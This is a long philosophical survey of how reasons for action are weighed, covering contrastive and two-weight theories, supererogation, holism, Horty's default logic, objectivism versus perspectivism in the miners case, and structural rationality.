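The solution is to ask what each option would spare you. Standing by spares you the burns you would suffer in the rescue, but you wouldn't suffer any burns by going to the café. So avoiding burns is a reason to stand by *rather than save the child*, but not *rather than keep the promise*. Philosophers call a reason contrastive if its weight, or whether it applies at all, depends on the alternative.

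Reasons must be contrastive and have separate justifying and requiring weights. If avoiding burns had a single weight of 500 against the rescue, you would be forbidden to save the child, since the reason to rescue has a weight of only 100. Let avoiding burns instead have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5 (500/5), the rescue 100/100 and the promise 25/25. Avoiding burns also counts in favour of keeping the promise rather than attempting the rescue, since you won't be burned at the café. The table gives both weights for each pair.

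| Pair | Weights for the first option | Weights for the second option | Permissible in this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by or save the child | 500/5 | 100/100 | Both |
| Keep the promise or save the child | 525/30 | 100/100 | Both |
| Stand by or keep the promise | 0/0 | 25/25 | Only keeping the promise |

Saving the child is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 is greater than 5 and greater than 30. Keeping the promise is permissible because 525 is greater than 100, and nothing favours standing by instead. Standing by survives the comparison with the rescue, but its justifying weight of 0 is less than the promise's requiring weight of 25, so it is impermissible. (The second row adds the weights of the promise and of avoiding burns. Reasons don't always combine so simply, but avoiding burns would be enough by itself to make keeping the promise permissible.)

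Standing by is therefore wrong because of the fairly light promise, not because of the child's life. This also explains why adding the café to your options can make standing by wrong. Standing by compares with the rescue just as it did before, but to be permissible it must now also survive a comparison with the café, and it doesn't.

Contrastive reasons are less ad hoc than they may sound, because we can describe them more familiarly as reasons against an option. The burns, for example, are a reason against saving the child. Tucker holds that a reason for standing by rather than saving the child is the same thing as a reason against saving the child rather than standing by, just as "Joe is taller than Jack" and "Jack is shorter than Joe" report the same relation. This would explain why the burns don't matter when you compare two options that both avoid them.

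A case of Dorsey's needs a different explanation. You can leave a stranger, Roy, alone, or you can beat him up and take his money, then either buy yourself a car or save ten lives through a charity. Suppose, as Dorsey thinks, that you may buy the car rather than save the ten, and that you may either rob Roy to save the ten or leave him alone. You still may not rob him to buy a car. This has the same pattern as Kamm's case, except that here you give up something, the car, by leaving Roy alone. Muñoz suggests that self-interest can justify not helping others but can't justify violating their rights. The benefit of the car would then have justifying weight against saving the ten but none against leaving Roy alone. Anyone who thinks self-interest can justify small violations of rights will want a less absolute rule, but the weight would still vary with the alternative.

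Justin Snedegar and others also use contrastive reasons to explain why evenly balanced evidence requires you to suspend judgment. When two reliable friends disagree about whether the number of books in an office is odd, their reports might tie as reasons for believing one answer rather than the other, but each might be too weak a reason for believing either answer rather than suspending judgment. Suspending judgment would then be better supported than either belief. This would give a single theory of weighing for belief and action, but explaining Berker's contrast between the two would still require explaining why the weights differ in this way.

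### Tenenbaum's objection

In *Brute Requirements* (2007), Sergio Tenenbaum criticises Gert, worrying that if reasons can justify far more than they require, people can switch between options arbitrarily. Suppose you give up a concert you were looking forward to and use the money to feed one hungry child. An hour later, you buy yourself an ordinary dinner with money that could have fed five children. You haven't changed your mind about anything, and you aren't tired of giving. Each choice alone could be permissible on the revised principle, but together they make little sense.

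Gert (2007), in *Reply to Tenenbaum*, answers that the two kinds of strength concern what one can rationally trade for what. He calls this objective rationality, and it doesn't depend on the person's other options. Subjective rationality is a separate notion that takes account of the person's motives and knowledge and is connected with competence and responsibility. Gert can therefore allow that the concert and the dinner are each worth what you gave up for them, while criticising the state of mind that led you from one choice to the other. Tucker similarly replies that two attitudes can each be permissible even though having both at once would be incoherent.

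These replies deal with the example, but they also limit what the weights can explain. If the switching is irrational, that is because of how the choices fit together, which weighing the reasons for each choice separately can't show. This limit seems acceptable, since any theory that often permits several options will need a further account of consistency over time. Chang's theory needs one too, because people are just as free to switch between options that are on a par.

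Tenenbaum also objects that nothing independent supports the claim that one reason can have two very different strengths, and he notes that parity could explain some of Gert's examples. Gert compares rationality with morality, where self-interest seems to justify without requiring. Tenenbaum replies that if morality is almost entirely about duties to others, we should expect self-interest to create no moral duties. Reasons in general have no such restriction. This is a fair point against Gert's theory of rationality. It does less damage to the moral version because it suggests why the two strengths differ there. Your own interests can excuse you from helping others, but you don't owe it to others to pursue them.

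In a later dispute, Portmore defended a maximising view of rationality, on which one should do what one has most reason to do. Gert (2014) argues in *Perform a Justified Option* that one advantage of his own distinction is that it helps explain why people so often have many rational options.

### What is best and what is required

"What you ought to do" can mean either what you are required to do or the best of your permissible options. In the second sense, perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, although you are required only to send a card. You can fail to do what you ought in this sense without doing anything wrong.

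An act is *supererogatory*, or beyond the call of duty, only if it is permissible and morally better than some other permissible option. Saving a child from a fire is a standard example. Philosophers disagree about what else is necessary, particularly whether the agent must sacrifice something. If so, sending flowers when a card would be enough, and no less trouble, would be better than required but not supererogatory.

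The idea can seem paradoxical. If an act is so good, why isn't it a duty? The standard principle gives no satisfactory answer, because it makes an act required whenever there is more reason to do it. The revised principle explains why saving the child is optional, but not why it is *better* than standing by. Muñoz proposes that one option is better than another just when it has more requiring weight. The rescue has 100 and standing by has 5, so the rescue is better. You therefore ought to save the child, in the second sense of "ought", even though you aren't required to. The same holds when keeping your promise is an option, since its requiring weight is only 30.

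Muñoz distinguishes reasons from *prerogatives*, which make an option permissible without making it any better. Your prerogative to avoid severe injury permits you to stand by, but it is no sign that standing by is good.

M. S. Bedke and Snedegar object that the two kinds of weight are defined by their effects on what is permissible or required, and these definitions don't cover which permissible option is better. Muñoz can reply that requiring weight may have effects beyond those in its definition. Others, including Tucker, introduce a third kind of weight, which measures how strongly a reason commends an option. This fits cases in which a kind act seems admirable although there is no pressure to do it. But it complicates the theory, and it is unclear why it is needed to explain the rescue, since the child's life seems both to make the rescue better and to count towards its being a duty.

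More surprisingly, Horton's collapsing building shows that, by Muñoz's measure, a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Suppose saving one person has 100/100, saving both has 200/200, and keeping your arms has 500/5. Doing nothing is permissible because the justifying weight of keeping your arms, 500, is greater than the requiring weight of saving both, 200. Saving only one is wrong because it has a justifying weight of only 100 against that 200, and it doesn't spare your arms. But saving one is better than doing nothing by Muñoz's measure, since 100 is greater than 5.

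Many philosophers have assumed that this can't happen. Horton avoids it by denying that you may save nobody if you are willing to sacrifice your arms. Muñoz thinks we should give up the assumption, because it makes sense only if right and wrong are higher and lower points on a single scale. His position fits what one would say to someone who refuses to save both people, since it would be perverse to advise that person to let both die on the ground that saving only one would be wrong.

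## How circumstances change reasons and how reasons combine

In the case of the burning building, the promise to meet a friend had a weight of 25. But if the friend had used threats to get you to promise, it might have no weight. Before weighing the reasons on each side against each other, we have to work out how much each reason weighs in the circumstances and how much several reasons on the same side weigh together.

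### Atomism and holism

Atomism is the view that if something is a reason for an action in one situation, it is an equally strong reason for that action in every situation. Dancy compared atomism to kitchen scales, on which a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever you put beside it. Holists reject atomism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most ethical theory seems to have taken atomism for granted until the end of the twentieth century, but holism may now have the upper hand, particularly since Dancy defended it in 2004.

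Holists describe four ways in which a circumstance can affect a reason without being a reason itself:

- A *disabler* stops something from being a reason. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but coercion may disable it.
- An *enabler* allows something to be a reason, like the enabling conditions that Dancy found in reasoning about a promise. Perhaps a creature's capacity to feel enables its wellbeing to give us reasons, so that we have reason to benefit beavers but not bacteria.
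- An *amplifier* strengthens a reason. If someone needs help, that is a reason to help them, and a stronger one if you are the only person who can.
- An *attenuator* weakens a reason. You may have less reason to help someone who got into trouble through their own fault.

Dancy also thinks that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another. The fact that people enjoy something is normally a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating others, their enjoyment is a reason not to help. Even some holists, including Garrett Cullity and Ralf Bader, reject this example. One could say instead that the enjoyment is no longer a reason either way, and that the humiliation is the reason not to help.

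An atomist can give a similar reply about the coerced promise. Perhaps the full reason was always that you promised *freely*, and this fact counts equally in every case. This reply is hard to refute without an independent way of telling a reason from its background.

Our attitudes to the people close to us provide a better test. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, imagines that he can save either his wife or two strangers. It seems permissible for him to save his wife, although two lives would normally outweigh one. Perhaps the marriage is a further reason to save her, or perhaps it amplifies the reason her life already gives him. If it were a separate reason as weighty as a stranger's life, it would presumably weigh as much when she only had a headache, and he could let a stranger die to fetch her an aspirin. An amplifier doesn't imply this, because a small reason can still be small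 when doubled. The atomist could reply that the further reason is that his *wife* would die, which is no reason to fetch aspirin. But then the atomist needs a separate reason for each size of benefit to her, and the amplifier explains more simply why these reasons grow with the benefit.

Tucker thinks holism is compatible with scales. He distinguishes a reason's *default* weight, which it has apart from any particular situation, from its *embedded* weight, which it has in a given situation. Conditions (enablers and disablers) and modifiers (amplifiers and attenuators) explain any difference between the two weights. The circumstances fix the embedded weights before we compare the two sides.

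Dalia Drai objects that nobody could assign the default weights in a principled way. Tucker answers that we can work backwards from our judgements about which actions are permissible, which he regards as ordinary scientific method. This is a reasonable answer if the resulting weights also give the right verdicts in new cases, but if each new case needs another modifier, the method can fit any set of judgements.

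### Whether holism rules out principles

Dancy argued that holism leads to particularism, the view that reasons depend on their circumstances in so many ways that no finite set of principles could describe them all.

The inference from holism to particularism is doubtful because a principle can include conditions. "A promise is a reason to do what you promised unless someone coerced you" is a general principle, but it fits holism because it makes a promise a reason in some situations and not in others. Dancy would have to show that the list of exceptions never ends. Holists do allow exceptions to have their own exceptions, but a list that includes these can still be finite.

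### Setting reasons aside

John McDowell described an unusual kind of disabling. If eating a third doughnut would be greedy, a virtuous person won't even be tempted by it. McDowell thinks this is because the pleasure of eating it gives such a person no reason at all to eat it. The requirement not to eat the doughnut, or the reasons that create this requirement, "silence" the pleasure.

This has an odd consequence when the reasons are closely matched. Suppose the reasons against eating the doughnut only just outweigh the pleasure. The pleasure then stops being a reason to eat it, so the reasons against eating it are unopposed.

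Joseph Raz proposed a less drastic way of setting reasons aside. An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner that when you spend your next bonus, you will consider only what is best for your daughter and ignore your own enjoyment of coffee. The bonus arrives, and you notice an espresso machine that you would love to own. On Raz's account, your enjoyment is still a reason to buy the machine, and it weighs as much as ever. The promise is a reason not to buy the machine for the sake of that enjoyment, but it is not a reason against buying the machine itself. You could still buy it for your daughter's sake if it turned out to be best for her.

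It follows that you sometimes ought to act against the balance of reasons. If your daughter is already very happy, the money may make little difference to her, and the balance may strongly favour the espresso machine. But your promise may still require you to spend the money on her. Raz welcomed this result, while Chang and others count it against his view.

Treating the promise as an ordinary reason would give much the same verdicts. If it is simply a weighty reason to buy whatever is best for your daughter, it outweighs your enjoyment in the original case and favours the machine if she loves steamed milk. But this simpler account doesn't explain why someone is at fault if they buy the right thing for the reason they promised to ignore.

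Daniel Whiting doubts that exclusionary reasons are reasons at all. The machine's price can be your reason for refraining from buying it, but Whiting argues that nothing can be your reason for refraining from *buying it for the sake of your enjoyment*. If so, nobody could respond to an exclusionary reason in the way it calls for. This objection relies on something like the Response Constraint, so people who think Beth's surprise party is a reason for her to go home have grounds to resist it.

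Sophie Keeling replies that Whiting underestimates our control over the reasons for which we act. We don't choose our beliefs at will, but we have enough control over them for others to assess them as rational or irrational. Keeling argues that if we have this sort of control over our beliefs, we also have it over which reasons we act on. Her reply is somewhat persuasive, but it makes exclusionary reasons resemble reasons for belief more than ordinary reasons for action.

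Something similar may happen with evidence. Suppose you seem to see a pink elephant in front of you, and then you learn that someone put a hallucinogen in your coffee. Many philosophers would say that the appearance is no longer evidence of an elephant, so the drug is a disabler. Now suppose you are flying a plane and have correctly calculated that you have enough fuel. You then learn that, at your altitude, there is a 50 per cent chance that you are short of oxygen, which causes errors in reasoning. Your calculations still seem to be good evidence about the fuel, but perhaps you are no longer permitted to rely on them. On one interpretation, the warning excludes the calculations from your reasoning, even though they are still evidence.

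### Whether weights add up

The simplest way to combine several reasons for the same option is to add their weights. There are two well-known kinds of counterexample.

If you are deciding whether to go for a run, heat is a reason not to go, and so is rain. But heat is easier to bear when it rains, so the two together may be a weaker reason to stay in than you would expect from either alone. Reasons can also overlap. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain. Adding these two weights would count some of the pain twice.

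A common answer to the first example is that heat and rain are not basic reasons. They count against running only because they would make it miserable, so we need to weigh the misery. Pain and severe pain may both be basic, but they overlap. Tucker points out that physical weights don't add up when objects overlap either. You can't find the weight of a phone by adding the weight of its processor to the weight of the whole phone.

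He therefore defends a restricted principle. If we hold all conditions and modifiers fixed, the weights of basic reasons for fully specified options always add up, provided the reasons don't overlap.

His case of Bert and Ernie is harder. A benefit to Bert alone has a weight of 10, as does a benefit to Ernie alone, but if an action would benefit both, the total is only 18. These reasons seem to be basic, and they don't overlap. Tucker answers that the weight of each benefit depends on its context. When both men benefit, each benefit might weigh 9, which gives the total of 18. Tucker therefore uses holism to defend the view that weights add up. Dancy thought holism would undermine that view, because he held that reasons combine "in peculiar and irregular ways".

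However, if we can lower each weight to 9 just because the total is 18, no total could refute the principle. The principle has content only if something else, such as a general rule about diminishing returns, determines what each benefit weighs.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar proposal about value. Suppose someone thinks they ultimately want only to be rich and to be famous, but being both would be worth less to them than the sum of the two values. Schwarz suggests that they should revise their list of what they want, perhaps by adding that they also want not to be both. He accepts that additivity, understood in this way, is compatible with any assignment of values to complete outcomes. Additivity is then a rule for listing the things that matter, and doesn't limit how much they can matter together.

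Ralph Wedgwood uses decision theory to give an independent argument for something like Tucker's principle. Roughly, suppose that each kind of reason ranks the options consistently, including risky ones, and that the overall balance of reasons does too. Suppose also that the overall balance matches any ranking that all the kinds of reason share. Then the overall balance must be a weighted sum of the separate kinds. Someone who accepts parity can question the assumption that the balance ranks every pair of options.

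### Horty's default rules

John Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, asks by what mechanism reasons support conclusions. His answer uses default logic, which studies rules that allow exceptions, such as the rule that birds fly. A default theory has three parts:

- *W*, a set of background facts;
- *D*, a set of default rules, each leading from a premise to a conclusion;
- <, a priority order, where *d*₁ < *d*₂ means that rule *d*₂ has priority over rule *d*₁.

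Any selection of the rules is a *scenario*. We test a scenario by combining the background facts with the conclusions of the rules in it, and then asking three questions about every rule in the theory:

1. Do the facts and conclusions entail the rule's premise? If so, the rule is *triggered*.
2. Do they entail that the rule's conclusion is false? If so, the rule is *conflicted*.
3. Is there a triggered rule with higher priority whose conclusion, given the background facts, rules out this rule's conclusion? If so, this rule is *defeated*.

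A rule is *binding* if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if the rules in it are exactly the binding ones. Horty adds a condition to stop rules from supporting themselves. Otherwise, a rule from "it will rain" to "it will rain" could justify a forecast with no evidence. On this account, a reason is the premise of a triggered rule.

Suppose you have promised to have lunch with a friend, and on the way you see a child drowning. The background facts are that you made the promise, that the child is drowning, and that you can't both have lunch and rescue the child. One rule leads from the promise to having lunch. The other, which has priority, leads from the child's danger to the rescue. Two rules give four scenarios to test, and both rules are triggered in all of them.

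| Rules in the scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Lunch | Rescue | No |
| Lunch | Rescue | Lunch | Neither | No |
| Rescue | Lunch | Lunch | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Both | Lunch | Neither | No |

In the last row both rules are conflicted because having lunch and rescuing the child together contradict the background facts, and a contradiction entails everything. Only the scenario containing just the rescue rule is proper. An *extension* of the theory is the set of everything that follows from the background facts and the conclusions of a proper scenario. Here the only extension includes rescuing the child and missing lunch, so that is what you ought to do. The promise is still a reason because it is the premise of a triggered rule.

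The test for defeat has to take the background facts into account. In Horty's lecture slides, a stronger rule defeats a weaker one only if their conclusions contradict each other by themselves, but having lunch and rescuing a child are incompatible only because of the circumstances. If the test ignored them, the scenario containing just the lunch rule would also be proper. The version used here follows *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which restates Horty's logic to build it into software agents.

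### Two equally strong claims

Suppose you have promised your only spare concert ticket to both Ann and Bea, and neither promise has priority. The scenario containing only Ann's rule is proper because giving Ann the ticket conflicts with Bea's rule and nothing defeats Ann's rule. The scenario containing only Bea's rule is proper for the same reason. The theory therefore has two extensions, one in which Ann gets the ticket and one in which Bea does.

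Horty (2012) develops two accounts of what you ought to do in such cases. On the *conflict account*, you ought to do something if it belongs to at least *one* extension. You therefore ought to give the ticket to Ann and also ought to give it to Bea, although it isn't true that you ought to give it to both. On the *disjunctive account*, you ought to do something only if it belongs to *every* extension. All that follows about the ticket is that you ought to give it to one of them. (Baum and colleagues attach these names the other way round.)

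The conflict account explains why you would owe an apology to whoever doesn't get the ticket. The disjunctive account works better as advice, since it doesn't imply that you ought to do two things you can't both do.

But relying on what every extension has in common can be risky when the reasons are evidence. In one of Horty's examples, you want to put a deposit on a yacht, and you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million dollars. Your parents have half a million each. Your brother says that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both are normally reliable. You inherit half a million in both extensions, but from a different parent in each, and each sibling contradicts the other. Since they may both be wrong, you should hesitate to pay the deposit.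 The ticket example doesn't carry this risk, because you did make both promises.

### Excluding rules and ranking them

Horty lets default rules have conclusions about priority, so a reasoner can work out which reasons are stronger instead of relying on priorities fixed in advance. Suppose Nixon is both a Quaker, which suggests that he is a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he isn't. If two authorities disagree about which of these rules is stronger, a further rule about which authority to trust can settle the matter.

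Default rules can also exclude other rules, and an excluded rule can't be triggered. For example, one default rule allows you to conclude that an object is red if it looks red. If you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, a second rule excludes the first. If you have also taken an antidote, a third rule excludes the second, so you can again conclude that the object is red.

These rules help in assessing Dancy's argument for particularism, which Horty discusses in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). As holists say, the object's red appearance is a reason in some situations and not in others. There are also exceptions to the exceptions, but three general rules cover all of these cases.

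Horty uses the same device for a case of Raz's, in which Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when deciding whether to send him to a private school. The promise excludes Colin's worry about undermining public education, so the good teaching at the private school settles the matter. Horty's exclusion works more like a disabler than like exclusion in Raz's sense, because only triggered rules provide reasons on Horty's account, so the excluded worry is no longer a reason at all. Raz held that it is still a reason, though not one to act on.

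Dancy and Schroeder, among others, have suggested that disabling a reason, or excluding it, is just an extreme way of weakening it. Horty objects that if exclusion meant falling below some threshold of strength, excluding one reason would exclude every weaker one. Suppose a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel orders you to ignore the major. The captain's order should stand, even though it is weaker than the major's. This objection works only if the major's order is still stronger than the captain's after the colonel has spoken. Someone who treats exclusion as weakening can reply that the colonel's order reduces the strength of the major's to nothing, making it weaker than the captain's.

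The logic mainly leaves out *how much* reasons weigh. It can represent the child's danger as a stronger reason than the promise, but not as four times as strong. This matters when small reasons accumulate. You might have a fairly good reason to go to a party, but be tired, short of money and due at work early the next day. Together these might justify staying at home. But if the rule for going has priority over each rule for staying, it defeats them one by one, however many there are. You can add a rule for the combination and give it a higher priority, but the logic doesn't determine what that priority should be.

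The ordering also doesn't distinguish between reasons that are exactly equal and reasons that are on a par, since in both cases neither rule has priority. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit extend this kind of logic to distinguish requiring reasons from purely justifying ones, but they too rank reasons without measuring them.

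## Reasons, limited information and rationality

To weigh the reasons for an action, we first need to know which facts count. In an example of Thomson's, you come home and reach for the light switch. Through a coincidence nobody could foresee, flipping it will cause a small lightning flash in your neighbour's home and burn the neighbour badly. If every relevant fact bears on what you ought to do, you ought not to flip the switch. Thomson accepted this conclusion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find it hard to believe.

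### Objectivists and perspectivists

Objectivists, including Thomson and Peter Graham, hold that what you ought to do depends on the facts of your situation, not on what you know or believe about them. They conclude that you ought to leave the switch alone. Perspectivists, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, hold that what you ought to do depends on your perspective, so you may flip the switch. Others think that "ought" has several senses. On their view, you ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but you may flip it relative to what you know. Objective reasons determine the first verdict, and subjective reasons determine the second.

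In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham uses a deadlier version of the case. Chen can flip a switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, but she doesn't know that the switch will also set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Graham thinks it is wrong for Chen to flip the switch, but that nobody should blame her. He argues that blameless wrongdoing is common. If I leave a cloakroom with your jacket because it looks just like mine, I violate your rights, though I am not at fault. Graham even thinks Chen would be to blame if she did *not* flip the switch, since as far as she knows, she would be refusing to help someone when she could easily help.

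The jacket example is weaker than it looks. I have to give the jacket back, but I would also have to if the wind had blown it into my garden, in which case I would have done nothing wrong.

Perspectivists disagree about what belongs to a person's perspective. If only beliefs count, people can escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, so Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, appeals instead to the evidence available to the person. Perspectivists also disagree about whether unknown facts are reasons. Kiesewetter's later work restricts reasons to facts within the agent's perspective. Lord allows other facts to be reasons but denies that they affect what the agent ought to do. Lord's view fits better with the common judgement that the ice on Parfit's frozen canal is a reason not to jump, even for someone who hasn't noticed it.

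### The miners

A case from Donald Regan and Parfit further challenges objectivism. In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer discuss a version in which a flood threatens 100 miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and your evidence makes each equally likely. If you block the shaft they are in, you save all of them. If you block the other one, they all drown. If you block neither, both shafts partly flood and ten miners die. The expected number saved by blocking one shaft is 50, the average of the two equally likely results.

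| Option | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Nearly everyone agrees that you should block neither shaft. Suppose the miners are in fact in A. Then, relative to all the facts, you ought to block A.

Objectivists can explain the light switch case by saying that you act on a justified but false belief about what you ought to do. They can't say this about the miners case, because you have no false beliefs. You know that blocking neither shaft isn't the best option, yet it still seems to be what you should do.

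One might object that you can't save all the miners, since you don't know where they are, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. Schwarz thinks you can save them in one sense but not in another. You can block shaft A, which amounts to saving them all, but you can't do anything that you *know* amounts to saving them all. An objectivist can say that the first sense is enough for an obligation, so this objection doesn't settle the dispute.

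Kiesewetter has a stronger argument. He gives it for a similar case of Frank Jackson's, in which a doctor must choose a drug for a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve the complaint. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, and she can't tell which is which. Applied to the miners, the argument goes like this:

1. Rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do.
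2. If you are an objectivist, you believe that you ought to block one of the shafts, because the best option is to block the right one.
3. So if you are a rational objectivist, you intend to block a shaft, and you gamble with a hundred lives.

In *Moral Decision Guides*, Holly Smith (2022) reports Graham's reply that some wrongs are more serious than others. A conscientious doctor would rather do the minor wrong of giving the safe drug than risk the major wrong of killing her patient. When we say that she "ought" to give the safe drug, we mean that it best serves her goals given the odds. This is the "ought" of practical rationality, which even the devil could use to decide how to cause the most suffering.

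Holly Smith objects that we would say the doctor *morally* ought to give the safe drug even if she didn't care about acting morally. Graham later replaced the doctor's actual goals with those she ideally ought to have. But people can have financial and athletic ideals as well as moral ones, and if the relevant ideal is moral, the "ought" seems to be moral too.

Graham also complains that critics who want morality to guide action rarely explain what they mean by that. But in these cases their meaning is fairly clear. Someone who accepts objectivism and knows all the probabilities still needs a further principle to decide what to do.

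Perspectivists can simply say that you ought to block neither shaft, but they need a rule for uncertainty. "Do whatever is most likely to be best" would give the wrong answer, because blocking A and blocking B each have an even chance of being best and blocking neither has none. Michael Zimmerman holds that an option is obligatory if and only if it has the greatest "prospective value", which depends on the agent's present evidence. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, rejects this version of perspectivism. His 2011 article leaves the rule open, provided that it requires the doctor to give the safe drug.

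### Two senses and one decision

People who distinguish several senses of "ought" can say that, in the miners case, you objectively ought to block shaft A and subjectively ought to block neither shaft. Kiesewetter and Graham, who agree on little else here, both object that someone deciding what to do asks a single question. You can believe both claims, but you can't rationally intend both to block A and to block neither.

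The natural reply is that the subjective sense should guide your decision. Holly Smith defends a two-level theory of this kind. Its upper-level principles determine which actions are objectively right, and its lower-level rules help people who can't apply those principles directly.

This raises the question of what the objective sense is for. One attractive answer is that it is an ideal guide, which we would follow if only we knew more. Muñoz and Spencer argue that even this is wrong:

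1. You know that you objectively ought to block shaft A or objectively ought to block shaft B.
2. If you ought to do one thing, and doing it involves doing another, you ought to do the other. For example, if you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France.
3. So you know that you objectively ought to block a shaft.
4. But it is not true that you subjectively ought to block a shaft.

You therefore know something that you objectively ought to do, and yet you shouldn't be guided by it.

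*Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), a blog post, replies that whether you objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one you *would* block. If you would block the wrong one, you objectively ought not to block a shaft. Muñoz and Spencer suggest that an all-knowing adviser would tell you to block a shaft in the course of telling you to block A. The post answers that the extra advice changes the situation. If the adviser could say only "block a shaft", you might follow the advice by blocking the wrong one, and a hundred people would die.

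This resembles the dispute about Professor Procrastinate, who perhaps should accept the invitation and write the review, but won't write it if he accepts. Maximalists would side with Muñoz and Spencer, because the best fully specified option includes blocking a shaft. The reply seems right about what a good adviser would say, but accepting it requires rejecting the second step, which is plausible.

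### What an adviser can truly say

Suppose an engineer who knows that the miners are in shaft A reaches you in time and says, "You ought to block shaft A." This statement seems true, and it seems to answer your question. Objectivists can explain this easily, but perspectivists have difficulty, because your evidence when the engineer speaks still supports blocking neither shaft.

Distinguishing senses of "ought" doesn't seem to help. If you had just said "I ought to block neither" and the engineer replied "No, you ought to block A", the two of you would seem to disagree, and you might then admit that you had been wrong. But if you were talking about your evidence and the engineer about the facts, you didn't disagree and you had nothing to take back. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane use such exchanges to argue that what an agent ought to do isn't relative to the agent's own information. On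 their view, it depends on the information of whoever assesses the claim. Kiesewetter objects that such views allow several incompatible truths about what an agent ought to do at one time.

His own solution is that what you ought to do depends on the evidence available to you when you act, not when someone says what you ought to do. By the time you act, the engineer will have told you where the miners are, so it is true that you ought to block A. Good advice is thus true partly because it gives you new evidence before you act. This also explains why you might say "I don't know what I ought to do" if you knew that an engineer was on the way.

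Kolodny and MacFarlane ask what happens if the advice doesn't get through. Kiesewetter considers three possibilities:

- If the engineer is out of earshot, you ought to block neither shaft. The engineer should agree, while regretting it.
- If you distrust the engineer, it depends on whether you have good grounds. If you don't, you are ignoring evidence that is available to you, and you ought to block A. If you do, blocking A would be reckless.
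- If the engineer decides to keep quiet about the miners, the engineer could truly say, "You ought to block neither." Kiesewetter thinks this would be misleading rather than false, because people who say such things normally imply that they have shared the best information they can.

The last answer is the hardest to accept. The engineer's main offence is presumably letting ten people die, although it would be natural to accuse the engineer of lying.

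Looking for evidence raises a similar puzzle. Suppose Jackson's doctor has to treat her patient tomorrow, and a night in the library would reveal which drug is the cure. It seems that she would find out there what she ought to do. But if what she ought to do depends on whatever evidence she has tomorrow, she could reach a true answer just as easily without going.

Kiesewetter therefore revises his view so that what you ought to do later depends on the evidence you *would* have by then if you looked for evidence as you ought to from now on. How you ought to look for it now depends only on your present evidence, so there is no regress. It is true this evening that the doctor ought to give the drug that is in fact the cure. If she neglects the library and it is too late to search in the morning, it becomes true that she ought to give the safe drug. But she doesn't have to act on discoveries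 she had no reason to expect. If her evidence favoured searching the library but the answer wasn't there, it doesn't matter that a former colleague could have told her by telephone.

This revision doesn't explain why *advisers* should share what they know, since the doctor may have had no reason to look for advisers. Here Kiesewetter concedes that sharing evidence doesn't literally help people answer the question of what they ought to do, but helps them with something else they care about, such as the patient's recovery. He compares this with belief. If a fair coin has landed out of sight, you ought not to believe that it came up heads, even if it did, but you still care about the truth.

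The comparison is good, but the concession gives objectivists part of what they wanted. On Kiesewetter's view, people deliberate with the ideal of doing what is in fact best, even though what is best doesn't determine what they ought to do. Perspectivism still seems the better account of the decision itself, since objectivists have to add a second "ought" to explain the miners case.

### Coherence among attitudes

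Limited information also matters to how reasons relate to rationality. In a case of Broome's, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she eats it. So rationality can't consist in responding to all the reasons there are. It might consist in responding to the reasons one *has*, meaning those that one's evidence makes available.

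Some irrationality doesn't seem to concern evidence or reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on a bike now, but doesn't intend to get on the bike. These attitudes violate structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, whatever their content. One of its best-known requirements is to intend the means that one believes necessary to one's ends. Others are to avoid contradictory beliefs and to intend what one believes one ought to do.

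We can recognise incoherence without knowing anything about the person's situation. To judge whether going to medical school is sensible for you, we would need to know about your prospects and what you would enjoy. But if you intend to go, believe you must take the entrance exam and don't intend to take it, we already know something is wrong. Substantive rationality, by contrast, usually means responding well to reasons. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse may be coherent and still be substantively irrational.

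### Bootstrapping and wide scope

Stephen Darwall showed in 1983 what is wrong with the view that people who don't intend the necessary means to their ends are irrational because their ends give them reasons to take those means. Suppose Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as she can and thinks this requires a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. She is incoherent. If her incoherence consisted in ignoring a reason, her plan would have given her a strong reason to use the cleaver. People could then create reasons for terrible or foolish actions just by adopting terrible or foolish ends. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

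Applying the means-end requirement only to reasonable ends doesn't help. As Wallace and Kiesewetter point out, people who don't take the means to their unreasonable ends seem just as incoherent as people who don't take the means to reasonable ones.

Broome's answer depends on what the word "requires" applies to. Let *E* mean that you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, let *M* mean that you intend the means, and let R stand for "rationality requires that". The requirement could take either of two forms:

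- Narrow scope: *E* → R(*M*). If you have the end and the belief, rationality requires you to intend the means.
- Wide scope: R(*E* → *M*). Rationality requires that, if you have the end and the belief, you intend the means.

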